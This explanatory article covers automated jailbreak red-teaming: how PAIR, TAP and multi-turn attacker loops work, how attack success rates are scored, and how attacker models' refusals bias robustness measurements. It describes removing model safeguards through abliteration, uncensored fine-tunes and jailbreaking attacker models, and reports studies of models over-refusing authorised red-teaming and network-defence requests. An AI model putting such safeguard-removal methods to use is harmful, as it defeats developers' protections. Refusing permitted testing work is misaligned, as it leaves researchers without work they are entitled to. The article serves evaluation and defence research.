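# Uncensored and abliterated open-weight models as substitute jailbreak attackers

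## What is a jailbreak attacker model, and why would it refuse its task?

A jailbreak attacker model is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that researchers use to write prompts meant to make another language model break its safety rules. Developers train most of the models they release to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with malware or for a message to harass someone. A jailbreak is a way around that training. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why safety training fails, defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it.

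People can write jailbreaks by hand, and developers employ testers, or "red-teamers", to do so before a release. This work is slow, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *HarmBench* that it cannot cover the range of situations that may arise once a model is deployed. These limits led to automated red-teaming, in which one model attacks a second and a third grades the results.

### One automated attack, step by step

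*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, an attack that later studies still use. It has three parts. The attacker is the model that writes the prompts. The target, which some papers call the "victim", is the model whose robustness the researchers want to measure. The judge is a model or classifier that decides whether the target's reply counts as a successful jailbreak.

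A run begins with a goal, usually a sentence describing something the target ought to refuse. The attacker receives standing instructions that explain its job and include the goal, then writes a candidate prompt. The target answers, and the judge scores the prompt and answer together. If the attempt failed, the prompt, answer and score go back to the attacker, which writes another prompt with its earlier failures in context. The loop stops at the first success or when it reaches a set limit on attempts. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these loops in parallel for each goal, with three rounds in each, so a target received at most 90 prompts per goal. The attacker only needs to send text to the target and read its answers, without access to the target's internals.

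PAIR is a one-prompt attack, even though the attacker may try many times. The attacker sees the whole history, but the target sees only the current prompt, so each prompt must succeed on its own. A multi-turn attack keeps the target in one continuing conversation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *MT-JailBench* that this is harder to defend against because the attacker can spread the objective over several messages, each harmless when read alone, and the target may already have accepted parts of the framing by the time the request becomes explicit.

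Some multi-turn attackers plan the whole conversation in advance, while others write each message after reading the target's latest reply. According to *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a fixed plan is simple but wastes turns because it ignores the target's replies, while an attacker that reacts to them usually needs a judge running inside the loop, which is expensive and can inflate the results. An attacker that reacts also has to follow a long conversation and keep track of its goal, and it can refuse at any turn.

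The judge often both guides the attacker and decides whether the attack succeeded. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-turn system in which the judge grades each reply 0 (no violation), 1 (violation) or 2 (severe violation). The attacker uses that grade to plan its next message, and the run counts as a success when the same judge gives a 2. The attacker may therefore learn to get high grades from that judge rather than to elicit real violations. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by having a judge that took no part in the attack score all the replies afterwards.

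### What the score counts

Researchers usually take their goals from a published list, most often HarmBench. Mazeika and colleagues wrote its 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 are text only and 110 involve an image. They cover seven subject areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Few studies run the full list. Zhang and colleagues use a standard subset of 159 behaviours, and Panfilov and colleagues base their main comparison on the first 50. HarmBench is nearly three years old, but Feng and colleagues still report results on it against GPT-6-Astra and other recent models.

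The main metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which the attacker gets a harmful reply from the target. A higher ASR means the target is more vulnerable to the attack. If the judge accepts a reply as harmful for 40 of 100 goals, the ASR is 40%.

ASR also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. ASR@25, the measure Panfilov and colleagues use, counts a goal as won if any of up to 25 attempts succeeds. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent (real ones are not quite, since the attacker learns from its failures). Its ASR on a single attempt is 5%, but its ASR@25 is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. A plain "ASR" in a paper's abstract may be either kind of figure. Rahman and colleagues report plain ASR for a procedure that allows eight turns and three retries per goal. The survey *SoK* (2026) likewise counts a goal as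 won if any reply within the turn budget scores at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. When Zhang and colleagues held the budgets and the judge fixed across five published multi-turn attacks, the ranking of the attacks changed substantially.

Judges also make mistakes, and researchers sometimes choose which kind to accept. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 examples. They picked Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, because it rarely called a harmless reply a jailbreak (7% of the time), although it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks in the sample. An attack success rate (ASR) from that judge is therefore probably too low, regardless of the attacker's skill.

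### Why a request to write an attack meets a refusal

Developers teach a model to refuse through further training. In the simplest form, they show it harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed in with ordinary questions and answers, and adjust it until it imitates both. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which refusals made up only about 5% of the training examples, and the resulting model responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Developers also commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the model learns from the ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to refuse the attacks that worked (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). According to the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI first trained the model on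 examples that reason through its refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on both harmless and harmful queries to sharpen the boundary between them.

The boundary is hard to place because harmful requests also contain harmless content. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of requests from a refusal-training set and keep the rest, so that a question about burgling an office filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A small Llama model refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before refusal training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When the researchers gave ordinary harmless examples most of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. Looser paraphrases got fewer refusals. The models were small and the training recipe was deliberately simple, and commercial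 developers take more care over harmless requests. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse requests that resemble its harmful training examples, even when the requests themselves are harmless.

An attacker's instructions closely resemble those examples. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) surveys the instructions used in automated attacks and finds that they often name the harm to elicit, assign the attacker a role and include worked examples. In PAIR, the attacker's instructions include the goal itself. The attacker therefore receives much the same request that the target is supposed to refuse, plus an instruction to find a way of getting it answered. If the two models have had similar safety training, the attacker is likely to refuse too.

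Rahman and colleagues found that most of the instruction-tuned models they tried refused to write attacks even when told explicitly that the task was red-teaming, the legitimate work of testing a model's defences. Only the Qwen-3 family complied across the full range of goals. Llama-3.3-70B produced a usable attack for roughly one goal in five or six.

Evidence from network defence suggests that telling a model a request is authorised may even make it more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to language models while defending computer networks in a sanctioned competition. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that stated the student's authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Part of that gap could come from students mentioning authorisation when the request was already delicate. Campbell and colleagues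 reworded refused requests to leave the authorisation out, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but rerunning only refused requests can only lower the rate. The numbers should not be applied to jailbreak attackers, because the models were older (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B) and defending a network is a different task from writing jailbreaks. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to treat a claim to be a security researcher as a warning sign, because people who want to misuse models often make that claim. That is a reasonable hypothesis for jailbreak attackers too.

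The refusal is also arguably correct. A model cannot check who is running it, and a jailbreak prompt that works for a tester works equally well for anyone else who obtains it. An attacker that refuses may therefore be behaving as its developer intended, even though the refusal is a problem for someone trying to measure the target.

### The dilemma

A strong safety-trained model may refuse to act as an attacker, and a model that complies may be too weak to find the jailbreaks that exist. Either failure lowers the attack success rate (ASR) and makes the target look safer than it is.

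The same attack success rate (ASR) can have different causes. Suppose a strong attacker refuses 80 of 100 goals and succeeds on 16 of the remaining 20, while a weak attacker tries all 100 and also succeeds on 16. Both have an ASR of 16%. In the first case, the target gave way on 80% of the goals tested, which is alarming, although the attacker probably agreed to pursue the milder goals, so the 80% may not extend to the rest. In the second case, every goal was tested, but poorly. The two cases can be told apart by the completion rate, which is the share of goals for which the attacker produces a usable attack.

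Real scores have the same ambiguity. Chao and colleagues used Mixtral, a cooperative open model, as the attacker and jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of goals and Claude 2 on none. Claude 2 was surely the more robust target, but a zero from one modest attacker doesn't show that it was close to perfectly robust. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and found that more capable attackers succeed more often, and that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. Researchers testing the newest and strongest targets are therefore the most likely to be misled by a low score.

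There are ways around this dilemma. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, got strong commercial models to serve as attackers by jailbreaking them first, and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that further training can turn a safety-trained model into an effective attacker. Both methods take extra work, and most researchers have preferred to start with a model that does not refuse.

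### Where cooperative attackers come from

Such a model is nearly always open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The International AI Safety Report (2026) points out that a developer cannot recall weights after release, and that users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model more easily than those of a closed one. This puts the public at risk, but it is convenient for testers. The best open-weight models were also less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a substitute attacker often starts out less capable than the target it has to beat.

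Four kinds of cooperative attacker appear in the literature:

- A lightly safety-trained model is one that its developer released with little refusal training, such as Vicuna or Mixtral-Instruct, the usual attackers in earlier studies.
- An uncensored fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further so that it stops refusing.
- An abliterated model is one whose weights someone has edited, without ordinary further training, to remove the internal direction that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers.
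- A helpful-only model is a developer's own version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse.

Uncensored and abliterated models are easy to get. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of them on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Helpful-only models are much harder to get. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) notes that leading AI companies use them internally for red-teaming, while outside researchers have had no access. To fill this gap, Zhao and Dong released their own imitation, built from open-weight models. A helpful-only model may still refuse its task. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* found that Anthropic's helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful prompts.

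## What do an attacker's refusals do to the measured robustness of the target?

An attacker's refusals make the target look safer than it is, because most scoring rules count an untested goal or turn in the target's favour. The size of the error depends mainly on how often the attacker refuses and how the test software handles those refusals.

### How often attackers refuse

Rahman and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B mostly refused to act as an attacker. It completed an attack on 16 of 100 goals against Llama-3.2-1B, 21 against Phi-3.5-mini and 17 against Qwen3-8B. All three targets are far smaller than the attacker, so a model of its size that didn't refuse should have done well. The attacks it completed were mostly weak, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to refusals filtering out the stronger ones. If they are right, the completion rate understates how much refusals distort the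 robustness measurement, because the model's attacks were weaker than it could have produced even on the goals it attempted.

Some of these refusals were obvious. The attack software requires every message to have fields for the tactics, the plan, the reasoning and the next prompt, so a plain refusal leaves it with no prompt to send. Others were harder to notice. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes filled in every field but wrote nothing adversarial, and the two models then had a long exchange with no jailbreak attempt in it. A judge will score that conversation as if the target had resisted a real attack. Enforcing the format in software doesn't prevent these empty attacks. Rahman and colleagues got fewer of them by extensively rewording the attacker's instructions, but there were still too many to use the model on the whole benchmark.

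*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. This is a rough figure from preliminary runs with a model that is now old. It also measures the share of requests refused, which can differ a lot from the share of goals left without an attack. If an attacker refuses 85% of requests at random but gets ten turns per goal, it will send at least one real attack on about 80% of goals.

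Models of similar size from different families can refuse at very different rates. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a training method in which a single model plays both attacker and target. As the attacker, Llama-3.1-8B refused 25% of 4,527 sampled requests, while three Qwen-2.5 models refused at most 0.11%. Some of the prompts the attacker had to rewrite were harmless, and one Llama checkpoint refused even to rephrase a question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge.

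### When the attacker refuses whole goals

Suppose an attacker completes attacks on a share *c* of the goals and wins a share *s* of those. The reported ASR is *c* × *s*. The test gives no evidence about the other 1 − *c* of the goals. The attacker might have won all of them or none, so the ASR it would have reached by trying everything lies somewhere in this range:

*c* × *s* ≤ true ASR ≤ *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*)

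One of Rahman and colleagues' runs had a completion rate of 17%. If, hypothetically, 60% of the attempted attacks succeeded, the reported ASR would be about 10%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 93%. The width of this range is the share of goals that the attacker refused, so a higher completion rate will narrow it but more goals won't. With 95% of goals completed and the same 60% success rate, the range would be 57% to 62%.

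Apart from judging errors, each success is a real jailbreak, so the reported ASR is still a sound lower bound on the target's vulnerability. Reading it as an estimate of that vulnerability would be a mistake.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to treat a low attack success rate as evidence of a robust target. Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, attacked GPT-4.1 and achieved none of the goals from AdvBench (another published list of harmful requests) and 0.5% of those from HarmBench. Those results alone would suggest that GPT-4.1 was almost immune. However, aligned reasoning models often recognised that the task was adversarial and censored themselves. After training as an attacker, the same model achieved 79% of the AdvBench goals and 71% of the HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1.

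Refusals do not explain that whole jump, because training also taught the model how to attack. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 16% and 29% before training to 73% and 70% after it, even though it did not start from near-total refusal. A Qwen3.5-9B that cooperated but had no training would therefore probably have scored well below 79%.

### Why dropping the refused goals does not repair the score

Leaving out the refused goals and reporting the ASR on the rest would probably overstate how vulnerable the target is. The refused goals are probably the more harmful ones, which a target with similar safety training is likely to defend against best. In the example above, leaving them out would raise the ASR from 10% to 60%.

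Suppose half of 100 goals are mild and half are severe. The attacker attempts 80% of the mild goals and 10% of the severe ones, and refuses the rest. Real attacks succeed on 60% of mild goals and 10% of severe goals, so an attacker that attempted every goal would have an ASR of 35%. This attacker succeeds on 24 of the 40 mild goals it attempts and, on average, 0.5 of the five severe ones. Its ASR is about 25% over all 100 goals, which is 10 points too low, and about 54% over the 45 attempted goals, which is 19 points too high.

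There is little direct evidence that attackers' refusals cluster in this way, but models asked to rate transcripts show the pattern. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), two models rated transcripts of safety audits. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly ones about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. Reading a transcript is a milder task than writing an attack, so an attacker's refusals might well cluster more strongly.

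*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examined bias audits that discard refusals before measuring whether a chatbot treats nationalities differently. The discarded replies all came from one of three models, which refused North Korean prompts up to 2.15 times as often as American ones, so discarding them removed a difference in treatment that the audit should have caught. Putting them back did not help much. A scoring tool based on word lists rated refusals as clean, which shrank the measured disparity, and none of the seven tools tested detected the difference in refusal rates. Jailbreak tests have the same problem. A single score cannot show both how robust the target is and how often the attacker refused, so the completion rate has to be reported beside it.

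A tester who knows the category of each goal can get a somewhat better estimate by computing the ASR within each category and weighting the categories by their share of the full list. In the example with mild and severe goals, this gives the correct 35%. The method works only if refusals are close to random within a category, and it can base the estimate for severe goals on very few attacks (five, in the example). Dropping refused goals can also make the target look too safe. If the attacker and target come from developers with different policies, the attacker may refuse some goals that the target would readily have complied with.

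### When the attacker refuses some turns of a conversation

A multi-turn attack can survive a refusal, because the attacker may cooperate again on the next turn. Let *h* be the chance that a real attack turn succeeds, *q* the attacker's refusal rate per turn, and *T* the number of turns. A turn wins only if the attacker cooperates and the attack works, which has probability *h*(1 − *q*). The conversation fails only if every turn fails, so its chance of success is:

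1 − (1 − *h*(1 − *q*))^*T*

With *h* = 0.1 and *T* = 10, an attacker that never refuses succeeds in 65% of conversations, and one that refuses on 30% of its turns succeeds in 52%. The table gives results for other values, all at *T* = 10.

| Chance of success per real attack turn | No refusals | 30% refused | 50% refused | 85% refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 65% | 52% | 40% | 14% |
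| 30% | 97% | 91% | 80% | 37% |

An attacker's refusals reduce the ASR by a larger proportion when the target is robust. At a 30% refusal rate, the ASR falls by about a fifteenth against the weakest target in the table, because the remaining turns are usually enough to jailbreak it, and by more than a quarter against the most robust target.

The formula assumes that each turn is independent and that a refusal uses up exactly one turn. Neither is quite true in practice. If the attacker always refuses the same 30% of goals and never refuses the others, it wins 46% of conversations instead of 52%, even with the same overall refusal rate. The rules for ending a conversation matter even more. With the same attacker and target, the 52% win rate falls to 40% if the software gives up after two refusals in a row, and to 19% if it gives up at the first refusal.

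One good remedy is to leave refused turns out of the count and ask again until the attacker has made ten real attempts. This restores the full 65% when refusals are random, but it doesn't help with a goal that the attacker will never pursue.

### Refusals that rise during the conversation

Refusal rates also change from turn to turn. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) took 466 medical questions that a patient might ask a chatbot and had an attacker follow each with three more messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacking another copy of itself, refused 8% of the time at turn 2, 32% at turn 3 and 54% at turn 4, although its instructions described it as a red-teaming researcher. GPT-4o-mini never refused in 1,398 turns. At turn 2, when Claude seldom refused, it got unsafe replies in 49% of conversations, compared with 28% for GPT-4o-mini against the same target.

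Late refusals lower the attacker's success rate most when the attack builds up slowly. Suppose a real attack has no chance of succeeding at turn 2, a 5% chance at turn 3 and a 25% chance at turn 4. The attacker would succeed in 29% of conversations if it never refused, and in about 15% at Claude's three refusal rates. If the chance were 10% at every turn, the same refusals would lower its success rate only from 27% to 19%.

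Sheoran and Hao's software could not detect refusals, so it sent each one to the target as if the patient had written it, and the judge scored the target's answer as a normal turn. At turn 4, the judge rated 34% of replies unsafe, or about 157 of 466, but only 215 of the messages behind those 466 replies were real attacks. The real attacks therefore succeeded at most 73% of the time, which assumes that the target answered all 251 refusals safely. That figure covers only the conversations that Claude was willing to continue. The refusals may also have made the target more cautious toward later attacks in the same conversation, since Claude stated in at least one of them that someone was testing ways to manipulate an AI. Sheoran and Hao therefore treat only the turn 2 figure as valid.

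A refusal that comes after the attack has succeeded can lower the average harm score without changing the attack success rate (ASR). *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four reasoning models as attackers against nine targets, using 70 harmful requests and ten-turn conversations. DeepSeek-R1 often withdrew on ethical grounds once the target had given it what it wanted. This did not affect its ASR, which measured only whether any reply reached the maximum harm score, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest ASR of the four at 90%, just ahead of Grok 3 Mini at 87%. Withdrawing did lower its average harm over all turns, which was 1.85 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.19 for Grok 3 Mini, which kept pressing for more detail. An average over turns penalises an attacker for stopping, whether it stops on ethical grounds or because it has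 finished.

### ADVERSA's pilot

Owiredu-Ashley built an attacker that was meant not to refuse and then counted its refusals, which few researchers do. The attacker was Llama-3.1-70B, fine-tuned on examples of attacks, and the targets were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The five goals were a phishing email, a fake academic abstract, a privacy violation and two pieces of malicious code. The attacker pursued each goal once against each target, for a total of 15 conversations of at most ten rounds each. In earlier, longer runs, it had drifted away from its goal.

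The three target models also judged every reply, scoring it from 1 to 5, and a jailbreak required a median score of at least 4. The attacker never saw the scores. When the attacker refused, the software logged the round and went on to the next one without sending anything to the target. Two refusals in a row ended the conversation.

The attacker won four of the 15 conversations, two against Claude and one each against Gemini and GPT-5.2. Three of those wins came in the first round. The attacker refused three times, each time with Gemini as the target and a malicious-code goal.

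Owiredu-Ashley writes that Gemini lost 3 of its 10 possible attack turns to these refusals, which would be a rate of 30%. But the paper's results table gives an average of 8.2 rounds over Gemini's five conversations, or 41 rounds in all, so the attacker refused in about 7% of them. The number of judgements is consistent with this. An average of 7.67 rounds over 15 conversations makes 115 rounds, and subtracting the three refusals leaves 112, which is about the number of replies each judge scored.

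This correction changes how much the refusals could have mattered. If each real attack has a 10% chance of success, a 7% refusal rate lowers the chance that a ten-turn conversation succeeds from 65% to 62%, and a 30% rate lowers it to 52%. One of Gemini's conversations ended with a jailbreak in round 1, so the other four must have run for all ten rounds. After the attacker's refusals, Gemini therefore still faced eight real attacks on one malicious-code goal and nine on the other.

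The small sample is a much bigger problem than the refusals. With only one conversation per goal and target, a single different outcome would change a target's ASR by 20 points. One success in five is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 72%, and two in five with a rate from 5% to 85%. The gap between Claude and Gemini comes entirely from one goal, a script for flooding a network, on which Claude complied in the first round. Owiredu-Ashley warns against treating any of these results as a stable property of a model.

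Owiredu-Ashley tentatively suggests that the wording of Gemini's own refusals may have triggered what was left of the attacker's safety training. Three refusals are too few to establish this, so it deserves a larger test. If it is true, comparisons between targets are less reliable than they seem, because an attacker that refuses more often against one target can move that target up the robustness ranking even if it is no better at resisting attacks. Refusals that are equally frequent against every target lower all the attack success rates but usually leave the ranking intact.

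### Counting refusals

Researchers who test AI agents on cybersecurity tasks face the same problem, and some have found ways to report it. For one benchmark, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refused runs as failures and gives the refusal rate beside the score, so readers can work out the range of possible true scores. However, the software stops a run at the first refusal it detects, which is the harshest of the rules compared above.

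*MobileCybench* (2026) gives a sense of what can be lost under that rule. It tests whether agents can find and trigger security flaws in mobile apps, and it counts both the refused turns and the runs in which they occurred. The provider blocked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 86 times in 66 runs when it was running on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The agent still triggered a flaw in 11 of those runs. Most blocked runs failed, so *MobileCybench* treats the agents' scores as a mixture of ability and blocking, and it does not estimate what the scores would have been without the blocks.

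Refusal counts can be too high or too low. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) inflates the refusal rate because its labelling rule treated most error messages from Anthropic's servers as refusals, including messages that only meant the servers were overloaded. *Beyond Success Rate* detects refusals by looking for apologies and policy phrases in the text, as well as blocks by the provider. A detector of this kind would miss the empty attacks that Rahman and colleagues describe. It would also miss the behaviour of Qwen3 235B in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, where the model often announced its tactics to the target or took the defender's side, and reached the maximum harm score on only 13% of requests.

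Catching such cases requires checking the attacker's messages as well as the target's replies. *Learning to Attack and Defend* uses a judge during training to score each attack prompt for coherence and for whether it pursues the goal. The same check would give a more accurate completion rate in an ordinary robustness test, provided that the judge does not refuse to score the prompts.

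## Which models have served as substitute attackers, and why were they chosen?

Most substitute attackers have been ordinary open-weight chat models that happened to cooperate, including Vicuna-13B and Mixtral-8x7B in the early papers and Qwen-3 more recently. Researchers explaining their choice mention cost and comparability with earlier work about as often as the model's willingness to cooperate. Few seem to have used a deliberately uncensored model.

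### How Vicuna and Mixtral became standard

PAIR originally used Vicuna-13B as its default attacker. By the July 2024 revision of the paper, Chao and colleagues mainly used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which they considered the best open model available. They compared it with Vicuna and with GPT-3.5, a commercial model with more safety training, by having all three attack Vicuna-13B on the same 100 goals.

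| Attacker | Goals won | Average prompts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 28.6 |

GPT-3.5 came last even though Chao and colleagues list it as by far the largest of the three. They suggest this is because Mixtral and Vicuna lack GPT-3.5's safety training, and because the researchers had more control over the output of open-weight models and could keep them to the required format more reliably. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to invent an assessment of its previous attempt before it had made one. Both reasons are hypotheses, and the comparison doesn't show how much of GPT-3.5's deficit came from refusals.

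Some of the gaps are also small. In another experiment in the same paper, Mixtral succeeded on 93% of goals against the same target, five points more than here. With only 100 goals, the nine-point gap between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 could be chance, though the 19-point gap between Mixtral and GPT-3.5 is less likely to be.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) extended PAIR into an attack called TAP. The attacker writes four variations of each prompt, an evaluator model discards those that stray from the goal, and the highest-scoring prompts go forward to the next round. Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods with Vicuna-13B-v1.5 because it was PAIR's default attacker. Using the same model for both meant that a difference in scores would reflect the method and not the attacker. With this small model, TAP succeeded on 94% of 50 goals against GPT-4o and 60% against Claude 3 Opus,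 while PAIR succeeded on 78% and 24%. This suggests that how the software uses an attacker can matter as much as which attacker it uses.

HarmBench (Mazeika et al.), which compared 18 attack methods on 33 targets, used Mixtral-8x7B in place of the closed models that some methods relied on as attacker or evaluator. The substitution was mainly to save money, but it also made it possible to compare how much computation each method used.

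Mazeika and colleagues accepted that the substitution could weaken the attacks, and it may have weakened some of them a lot. TAP succeeded on 42% of HarmBench's standard goals against GPT-4 Turbo. A variant with Mixtral as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge succeeded on 82%, although the two runs may have differed in other ways too.

### Vicuna and Mixtral were not uncensored models

Nobody had removed refusal behavior from these early attackers, although people sometimes describe them as uncensored. Vicuna's developers trained Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, on conversations with closed models such as GPT-4, so that it learned to imitate a commercial assistant. Those conversations presumably contained some refusals, which Vicuna would have learned to imitate too. According to Mazeika and colleagues, Mixtral's training included no specific safety measures, yet it still refuses the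 most egregious direct requests.

One of HarmBench's 18 methods sends the harmful request unaltered, which gives a rough measure of how readily each model complied. The table shows how often this method worked on the standard goals.

| Model | Direct harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 13.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 16.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 35% |
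| Mixtral-8x7B | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B | 83% |

By this measure, Vicuna complied with direct harmful requests no more often than GPT-3.5, and much less often than the November version of GPT-3.5, the one Chao and colleagues list. This makes safety training a less likely explanation for why GPT-3.5 scored lower than Vicuna as an attacker, and formatting a more likely one. The evidence isn't decisive, because a model may respond differently to a request to write a jailbreak than to a direct harmful request, and the low figures may reflect some poor answers as well as refusals.

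Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful output. It complied twice as often as Mixtral and would have been an obvious candidate if compliance had been the main criterion, but none of these three papers used it as the attacker.

Community "uncensored" models, by contrast, were made by removing refusals from an existing model or set of training conversations. A common method in 2023 was to delete refusals and moralising replies from the conversations and train a model on the rest. Other developers trained a finished chat model further until it stopped refusing. WizardVicuna-30B-Uncensored was made by the first method, and names like this one probably explain some of the confusion with Vicuna itself.

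Early papers used uncensored models for supporting tasks. Mehrotra and colleagues had WizardVicuna-30B-Uncensored write 123 new harmful goals as variations on existing ones, but used Vicuna as the attacker. Mazeika and colleagues had an uncensored chat model write replies that begin with a refusal and then comply anyway, to test whether judges could be fooled. Both tasks require a model that will write harmful text on request, but not one that can jailbreak a target.

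### Attackers in 2025 and 2026

ADVERSA used a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, the clearest recent example of a deliberately uncensored attacker, and Owiredu-Ashley counted its few remaining refusals. The other recent evaluations discussed here used models with their original training intact, and none used an abliterated attacker.

In *Stepwise Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Code LLMs*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain why their team decided against uncensored models in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition in which some university teams build code-writing models and others try to jailbreak them. They object that open models with little safety training, such as Vicuna-1.5, still refuse some of the time, so the software may have to check each prompt and ask again. They also consider Vicuna and community uncensored models weaker than the models of leading developers.

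Liu and colleagues decided against fine-tuning a stronger model to stop refusing because they feared that this would damage its abilities and make it unreliable. A large custom model would also have been slow and awkward to host. Instead, they used Llama-3-70B-Instruct through a commercial service and induced it to cooperate. They call the result a "helpful-only model", although its developer had trained it to refuse harmful requests. Their system led the leaderboard in the second tournament, which shows that the approach was workable. However, that position reflects the whole system rather than the attacker model alone, and they give no measurements to support their complaints about uncensored models.

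*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025), from another team in the challenge, also used a safety-trained Llama, Llama-3.3-70B, to write sets of five questions that start from a harmless programming or security request and gradually become more malicious. Depending on the type of question, these attacks succeeded 31.5% or 53% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 77.5% or 44.5% against Amazon Nova Pro.

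The same model completed attacks on only about a fifth of goals for Rahman and colleagues, perhaps because the task was different. Horal and colleagues asked it for a series of questions in a single subject area, each resembling ordinary technical work, while Rahman and colleagues needed it to pursue 100 openly harmful goals over whole conversations. A model's refusal rate as an attacker therefore depends on the attack as well as the model, so a researcher can't assume that a rate reported in one paper will hold for a different attack.

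In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) at Cisco tested eight open-weight models in multi-turn conversations, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as both attacker and judge. They say they chose it because a baseline model gives consistency. The choice is surprising because GPT-3.5 had been the weakest attacker in PAIR's comparison and was more than two years older than several of the targets. They do not report how often GPT-3.5 Turbo refused.

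Despite its age, it succeeded against some targets, with an ASR of 93% for Mistral Large 2 and 87% for Llama-3.3-70B. If the judge was right, these scores are strong evidence of vulnerability. The low scores are harder to interpret. Google's Gemma-3-1B had the lowest multi-turn ASR, at 26%, compared with 40% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on safety.

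However, the order was reversed when each model received 1,024 single prompts from a database. Gemma failed on 15% of those prompts and GPT-OSS-20b on 6%. Gemma may be better at resisting long conversations, but it is also a tiny model and may have been unable to produce what the attacker wanted. GPT-3.5, the attacker, may also have refused more often or attacked less well in some conversations than in others. Without a count of its refusals, we can't tell which of these explains the result.

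### Models that cooperate without modification

Rahman and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen-3 as attackers because it complied consistently. The older Qwen-2.5 models also almost never refused in the self-play experiments, so compliance seems to be a long-standing trait of the Qwen family. Even the smallest Qwen-3 attacker, with 0.6 billion parameters, succeeded on 65% of goals on average, and the 8-billion-parameter version succeeded on 76%.

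Rahman and colleagues considered removing another model's safety training but decided against it because they lacked the time and resources, and thought such work belonged in controlled settings with restricted access. They consider the shortage of willing attackers the most significant limit on how far their results generalise, because a more capable or differently trained attacker might do better or worse. Three of their nine targets were Qwen-3 models, the same family as the attacker.

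The arrangement is also fragile because only the company decides how much refusal training the next Qwen release will have. A stricter version would leave researchers with an older attacker model or none. Rahman and colleagues argue for shared testing facilities that would give researchers controlled access to suitable models, so they would not have to rely on whichever model happens to comply.

A cooperative model can still be a poor attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* gives an example from Qwen2.5-14B before it was trained for the task. The model wrote a jailbreak prompt when asked, but included commentary that revealed the prompt's purpose to the target. It also set up a creative-writing scenario without using it and merely reworded the original harmful request, and the target refused.

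### How old attackers stay in use

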